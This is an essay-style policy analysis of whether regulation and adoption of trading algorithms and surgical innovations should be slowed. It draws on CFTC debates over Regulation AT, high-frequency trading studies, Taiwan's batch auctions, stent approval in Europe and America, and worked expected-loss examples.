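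Dan Berkovitz, who had voted against withdrawing Regulation AT, supported the principles as a first step. *CFTC OKs Electronic Trading Rules, Revises Bankruptcy Code* (2020) quotes him as saying, "Something, after a decade, is better than nothing." Behnam, the only dissenter, replied that no rule would be better than this one. He pointed out that the agency itself believed exchanges were already dealing with most of the risks, so the rule might change nothing. He added that it could also give the CFTC a "blank check" to decide later what the principles meant. He complained that the agency had dropped Regulation AT without first studying how such controls had performed when the oil price collapsed.

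Behnam has the better case on specific controls. The EU has required five named types of control since 2018 without fixing their limits, so a list does not have to become obsolete as Tarbert feared. Self-interest is also a weak safeguard, since it did not protect Knight, and few firms had more to lose. Behnam cited an episode in autumn 2019, when the volume of data from trading in one interest-rate future rose tenfold. The exchange increased its penalties afterwards, but Behnam thought that CFTC rules limiting messages could have prevented the problem.

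The loss of access to source code probably matters less. The CFTC would have needed a large staff to find a fault like Knight's among millions of lines of code, and it can still subpoena code after an accident. Code also reveals less about a program that learns its strategy from data. In the Flash Crash, the code of the fund's selling program would have shown regulators that the program ignored price, but not how other traders' programs would respond.

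### What checks on one firm can't see

Suppose ten firms each have a hard limit of $500 million, and the same news leads all ten programs to sell up to that limit. Together they sell $5 billion of shares without breaking a rule or making a mistake. Each firm's risk team sees only its own orders, so it can't tell that nine others are doing the same. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure how their own orders move the market during the day and adjust their limits accordingly. That could slow a large seller like the fund in the Flash Crash, but a firm with a small share of the selling would see little reason to stop.

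Testing has a similar limitation. A firm can replay the prices of 6 May 2010 and check that its program doesn't trade erratically, but the recorded trades don't change in response to the program's orders. The test therefore shows how the program responds to a crash, but not whether it would help cause one. To find that out, someone would have to run many firms' programs against one another. Firms have good commercial reasons not to share them, and the CFTC has dropped its plan to ask for the code in advance. The Bank of England's simulations of herding by AI agents are a step towards this, but they use model agents instead of firms' actual programs.

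An exchange can see every order in its own market, but not the orders that the same firms send elsewhere. Price bands and market-wide circuit breakers avoid part of this problem because they react to the price, which reflects everyone's trading. But this also means they act only after the price has moved. The American circuit breaker doesn't stop trading until the market has fallen 7 per cent, and sales made during the fall are usually not reversed.

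## Would slower deployment have done better?

Even if hospitals and trading firms adopted these systems before anyone understood their failures, a slower start might have done more harm than good. No test covers every situation a robot or a trading program will face in use. While people wait for better evidence, some patients miss an operation that would have helped them, and investors pay more to trade.

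### The case for holding back the rules

On the blog Technology Liberation Front, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer makes a general case against slowing deployment. He accepts that technology develops faster than the law, but he rejects the usual remedy, the precautionary principle, which he describes as restricting an innovation until its developers can prove it will cause no harm. He also complains that scholars who call for early control seldom explain what the controls should be. He expects societies to "muddle through", as they have before.

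Early rules can also address the wrong problem. A regulator writing rules for the da Vinci in 2000 would probably have focused on the machine, but the extra deaths in the LACC trial came from the minimally invasive operation, with or without a robot.

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that legislators who wait keep a real option, which in finance is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. They can still act once they know more. According to an earlier post on Technology Liberation Front, waiting is valuable when a decision is hard to reverse, has uncertain results, and can be postponed.

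Suppose a rule would cost firms $100 million a year. It has an even chance of preventing $300 million of losses a year, and otherwise it prevents nothing. Everybody will know which in two years.

| Policy over ten years | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and never repeal it | $500 million |
| Wait two years, then adopt it only if it works | $800 million |
| Adopt it now and repeal it after two years if it doesn't work | $900 million |

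Waiting to regulate is better than passing a permanent rule but worse than passing one that legislators can easily repeal. Rinehart's argument therefore depends on rules being hard to remove, and an expiry date would address much of it. He adds that waiting doesn't leave a gap in the law, because agencies already have powers such as product recalls. That was largely true of surgical robots, which the FDA could refuse or recall long before it drafted any guidance on them.

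### Harm that nobody can undo

Thierer and Rinehart are writing about when to pass laws, but the same three conditions apply to a hospital deciding when to buy a robot. It can't easily go back once it has bought the robot and retrained its surgeons, it doesn't know how its patients will fare, and it could wait two years to buy. Rinehart quotes two economists, Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who describe the choice as one between "adopting now or deferring the decision until later", which fits a hospital at least as well as a legislature.

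Waiting is useful only if information arrives in the meantime. One hospital can wait and learn from the others, but if they all wait, nobody finds the failures that appear only in use.

Fixing problems as they appear also works badly when the harm is permanent. An investor who loses money can in principle get it back, but a woman whose cancer returned after keyhole surgery was not helped by the change in practice after 2018. She had not fully chosen that risk, since no one had measured it. Investors whose stop-loss orders sold their shares for a cent in the Flash Crash had even less say in how other people's programs worked.

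Thierer's optimism depends on people being able to change course once they discover a problem. Surgeons largely did so after LACC, but this has been harder in trading.

### What fast trading saved and what it cost

Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange typed in the best current prices for each stock and could barely keep up. The exchange then let software publish the prices, which gave trading programs more up-to-date information. It started with six stocks on 29 January, added more than 200 over the next two months and switched the rest over on 27 May.

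Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, compared shares that had already switched with shares still waiting. Anything that moved the whole market, such as that year's rise in share prices, affected both groups and so dropped out of the comparison. They followed 1,082 shares for eight months and sorted them into five groups by company size.

In the most active group, electronic messages rose by about 50 per cent, a sign that programs were doing more of the trading. For the largest companies, the cost of an immediate trade fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), compared with an average of about 3.6. On a $10,000 purchase, that saves 17 cents out of about $3.60. The researchers found no reliable effect for the two groups of smallest companies, but the exchange had switched most of those shares on the last day, which left little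 to compare.

Much of the saving came from programs that withdrew or changed an offer when news made it out of date. Previously, better-informed traders often took such offers before the poster could update them, so posters had to charge everyone more to cover the losses. The researchers were surprised that the firms posting offers also kept more revenue per trade. They suspect competition was weak because few firms had good programs yet.

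By 2015, reacting to news had become a race. When the price of an index future jumps in Chicago, related offers elsewhere are briefly out of date. Some programs rush to take those offers while the traders who posted them rush to cancel. Ordinary market data include only the successful attempts, because a failed attempt leaves the order book unchanged. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include failed attempts. The records covered 350 large companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. They counted a race when at least two traders competed for the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

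| Races in shares of the 100 largest companies | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 |
| Typical winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Part of all trading volume | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

Aquilina's team estimate that trading would be 17 per cent cheaper in a market without these races. The races cost other traders about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and the researchers agree that ordinary households need not worry about it. Extrapolating from nine weeks of trading in London, they estimate the total across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

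Both studies later appeared in leading journals, Hendershott and colleagues in 2011 and Aquilina and colleagues in 2022. The saving of 0.17 is the effect of one technical change in 2003. The cost of 0.5 comes from comparing the market of 2015 with an imagined one in which programs still trade but gain nothing from being first. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show that fast trading did more harm than good. Aquilina's team say that automation made trading clearly cheaper overall, mostly by the mid-2000s.

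Slower adoption would therefore have delayed the saving, and the races would probably have started anyway once the programs arrived. Neither study estimates the cost of crashes, which are the critics' main concern. An eight-month comparison in 2003 could not have included a crash caused by these programs, because few firms were running them yet.

### Two ways to be wrong

In surgery, hospitals can adopt a technique that turns out to be worse, or hold back one that turns out to be better. Suppose a new cancer operation will prove either as bad as keyhole surgery in the LACC trial, where disease-free survival was 11 percentage points lower, or as good as robotic surgery in the REAL trial, where it was about 4 points higher. The trials covered different cancers and lengths of follow-up, so they are used here only to give realistic effect sizes. Suppose also that a thousand patients a year need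 the operation and that a trial takes five years.

If hospitals adopt the operation at once and it is worse, 550 extra patients relapse or die (1,000 × 5 × 0.11). If they hold it back and it is better, 200 extra patients relapse or die (1,000 × 5 × 0.04). The expected loss from each choice is its number of extra patients multiplied by the probability that the choice is wrong.

| Chance that the operation is worse | Expected loss if adopted at once | Expected loss if held back |
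|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 180 |
| 30% | 165 | 140 |
| 50% | 275 | 100 |

The two losses are equal when the chance is about 27 per cent. In general, the break-even chance is *b* ÷ (*b* + *h*), where *b* is the benefit per patient if the technique is better and *h* is the harm per patient if it is worse.

For cervical cancer, the bet was less attractive than this, because surgeons hoped that keyhole surgery would make recovery easier, not improve survival. Suppose patients would accept one extra relapse in 100 in return for an easier recovery, so that *b* is 0.01. Adopting keyhole surgery at once then made sense only if the chance of harm as large as LACC found was below about 8 per cent. The trials in other cancers probably did not justify an estimate that low.

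If the trial takes equally long under both policies, its length doesn't affect the break-even point, because doubling the length doubles both losses. But the policy can change how long the trial takes. Early adoption can slow recruitment, as it probably did in the LACC trial, while holding an operation back leaves few surgeons able to take part.

| Trial length if adopted at once | Trial length if held back | Adopting at once is better if the chance of harm is below |
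|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 27% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 15% |
| 5 years | 10 years | 42% |

If nobody ever runs the trial, a worse operation can go on harming patients indefinitely.

The calculation gives equal weight to relapses that surgeons caused and relapses that they failed to prevent. Many people would give more weight to the first kind, especially if the patient didn't know about the risk. Counting each caused relapse twice lowers the break-even point from 27 to 15 per cent, as does doubling the trial's length under early adoption.

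### Stents in Europe and America

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) estimates both errors for coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. During the study period, 2004 to 2013, a manufacturer could sell a stent in Europe after showing that it was safe. The FDA also required proof that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial.

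| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents a doctor could choose from, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Stents with a published trial | 20% (of those sold only in Europe) | 85% |
| Average number of patients in those trials | 280 | 1,313 |

Stents sold in both Europe and America reached America ten months later. To measure the value of the extra trials, Grennan and Town tracked which stents European hospitals used each month. While a stent was in an American trial, its use in Europe grew and became steadier, as if doctors were learning from the results. Stents outside such trials showed neither pattern. Doctors appeared to learn almost nothing from ordinary use, and Grennan and Town point out that nobody was systematically linking the stents to patient outcomes.

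In their model, patients and manufacturers together did best when trials lasted at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum, while Europe could have gained 3 to 7 per cent by testing more. The model therefore supports slower deployment in Europe, but not in the United States.

The estimates assume that doctors' choices reflect how good a stent is, and they cover only stents. Most surgical robots reach the American market through a lighter review than stents do, which suggests, but does not prove, that more testing of robots would have been worthwhile.

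Grennan and Town also weaken the claim that use is bound to reveal failures. Thousands of doctors can use a device and learn little about it if nobody records the results. In their model, the gain would be 15 to 18 per cent if records kept after release taught doctors as much as trials do, at no extra cost. That is an extreme case, but it is the best argument here for registries, which could let patients have a device sooner without leaving doctors ignorant for longer.

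### Releasing an operation in stages

Surgeons have a framework for introducing new operations gradually. IDEAL, published in *The Lancet* in 2009, divides the life of an operation into five stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Idea | A surgeon tries the operation on one patient or a few |
| Development | A few surgeons refine it and report every case |
| Exploration | More surgeons learn it, record their results together and prepare a trial |
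| Assessment | A randomised trial compares it with the standard operation |
| Long-term study | Registries look for rare or late harm |

Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer became common while the assessment stage was still under way. The IDEAL framework came too late to prevent that, since the LACC trial had started recruiting a year earlier. The framework is also voluntary, so a hospital can buy a robot and use it for an operation that has not been through all the stages.

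Limiting a new operation to some hospitals does not by itself reduce the expected loss much. In the earlier example, where the operation has a 30 per cent chance of being worse, the expected loss is 140 patients if it is held back and 165 if it is adopted everywhere. Giving it to one patient in ten leads to an expected loss of about 143, a weighted average of the two. But if the limited release is organised well enough to produce an answer in three years instead of five, the loss falls to about 86. A limited release is therefore worthwhile mainly when it speeds up learning, and a company that releases a robot slowly without comparing patients' results gains little of that benefit.

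The New York exchange's change in 2003 shows that staging can produce evidence almost by accident. But the working paper came out five years after the last share switched, too late to affect the rollout.

### Auctions every few seconds

Races exist because exchanges handle messages one at a time. Suppose six equally fast firms see the same news, and one of them has an out-of-date offer in the order book. That firm tries to cancel the offer while the other five try to take it. Its cancellation has only a one-in-six chance of arriving first.

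Before he helped measure the London races, Budish and two colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at a single price. This gives traders time to cancel outdated orders, and being a millionth of a second faster rarely helps. Markets Media's *Batch Auctions Combat HFT* describes the aim as replacing competition on speed with competition on price.

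Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared shares in Taiwan's 100 largest companies with shares in South Korea, which had made no such change. After the switch, traders in Taiwan lost more to people who accepted their out-of-date offers before they could update them. Heavily traded shares became more expensive to trade, while the cost of trading less active shares barely changed.

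Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the same event, reporting smaller gaps between buying and selling prices and more than twice as many shares on offer after the switch. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with a commercial interest in continuous trading, so the academic study deserves more weight. But that study isn't decisive either, because the switch coincided with the start of the pandemic. Auctions also have no running price gap, so the researchers had to construct an equivalent from the orders left over after each one.

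Slower auctions are not always better. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that market quality in Taiwan improved overall between 2010 and 2014, as the exchange cut the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five. Perhaps 25 seconds was too slow and continuous trading is too fast, at least for popular shares.

According to The Taiwan Monthly, people had studied and discussed continuous trading for nearly ten years before Taiwan's exchange launched it. But the exchange moved all its trading at once, which left no Taiwanese shares under the old system for comparison. Researchers might have learned more from a staged switch than from some of those years of discussion.

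Brian Mannix, a researcher at George Washington University, agrees that racing is wasteful. *Finding – and Fixing – Flaws in Financial Market Microstructure* (Mannix, 2016) compares it to a short fishing season, in which owners buy bigger and faster boats to compete for the same fish. But he would leave the solution to competition between exchanges, some of which could offer auctions or short delays to traders who want them. In his *Public Interest Comment on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's Concept Release* (Mannix, 2013), he urged the CFTC, which was collecting ideas for what became Regulation AT, not to force everyone to trade in the same way.

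This is a sensible way to avoid committing to the wrong design, but exchanges have a reason not to try it. Trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading, and exchanges earn much of their revenue from volume. By 2021, Cboe was the only American operator allowed to hold batch auctions, and it planned to run them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. Aquilina's team add that the firms winning the races also have a strong incentive to keep the current system. This is the entrenchment Collingridge feared, and it counts against Thierer's expectation that people will adapt once they notice a problem.

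### Why a market is harder to change in stages

If one hospital adopts a robot and another doesn't, the first hospital's choice has little effect on the second's patients. Researchers can compare the two groups, and if the robot proves harmful, the harm is limited to the hospital that uses it. The main difficulty is how long the comparison takes, since cancer may take years to return.

Changes to a market can be tested faster, because an exchange can measure the cost of trading within days and could, in principle, reverse a change overnight. But shares are not independent of each other as patients are. If half of them switch to auctions, fast traders may move to the other half, and the comparison will then exaggerate the difference. Traders can also move between exchanges. Indriawan's team warn that a new auction market may attract different customers, which would make it hard to tell whether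 auctions work better.

A pilot can also miss a danger that depends on how many firms use a program. If one firm's program sells 100 futures contracts after a sharp fall, the price will barely move, but 50 firms running the same program will try to sell 5,000 at once, several times as many as buyers were bidding for at the worst point of the Flash Crash.
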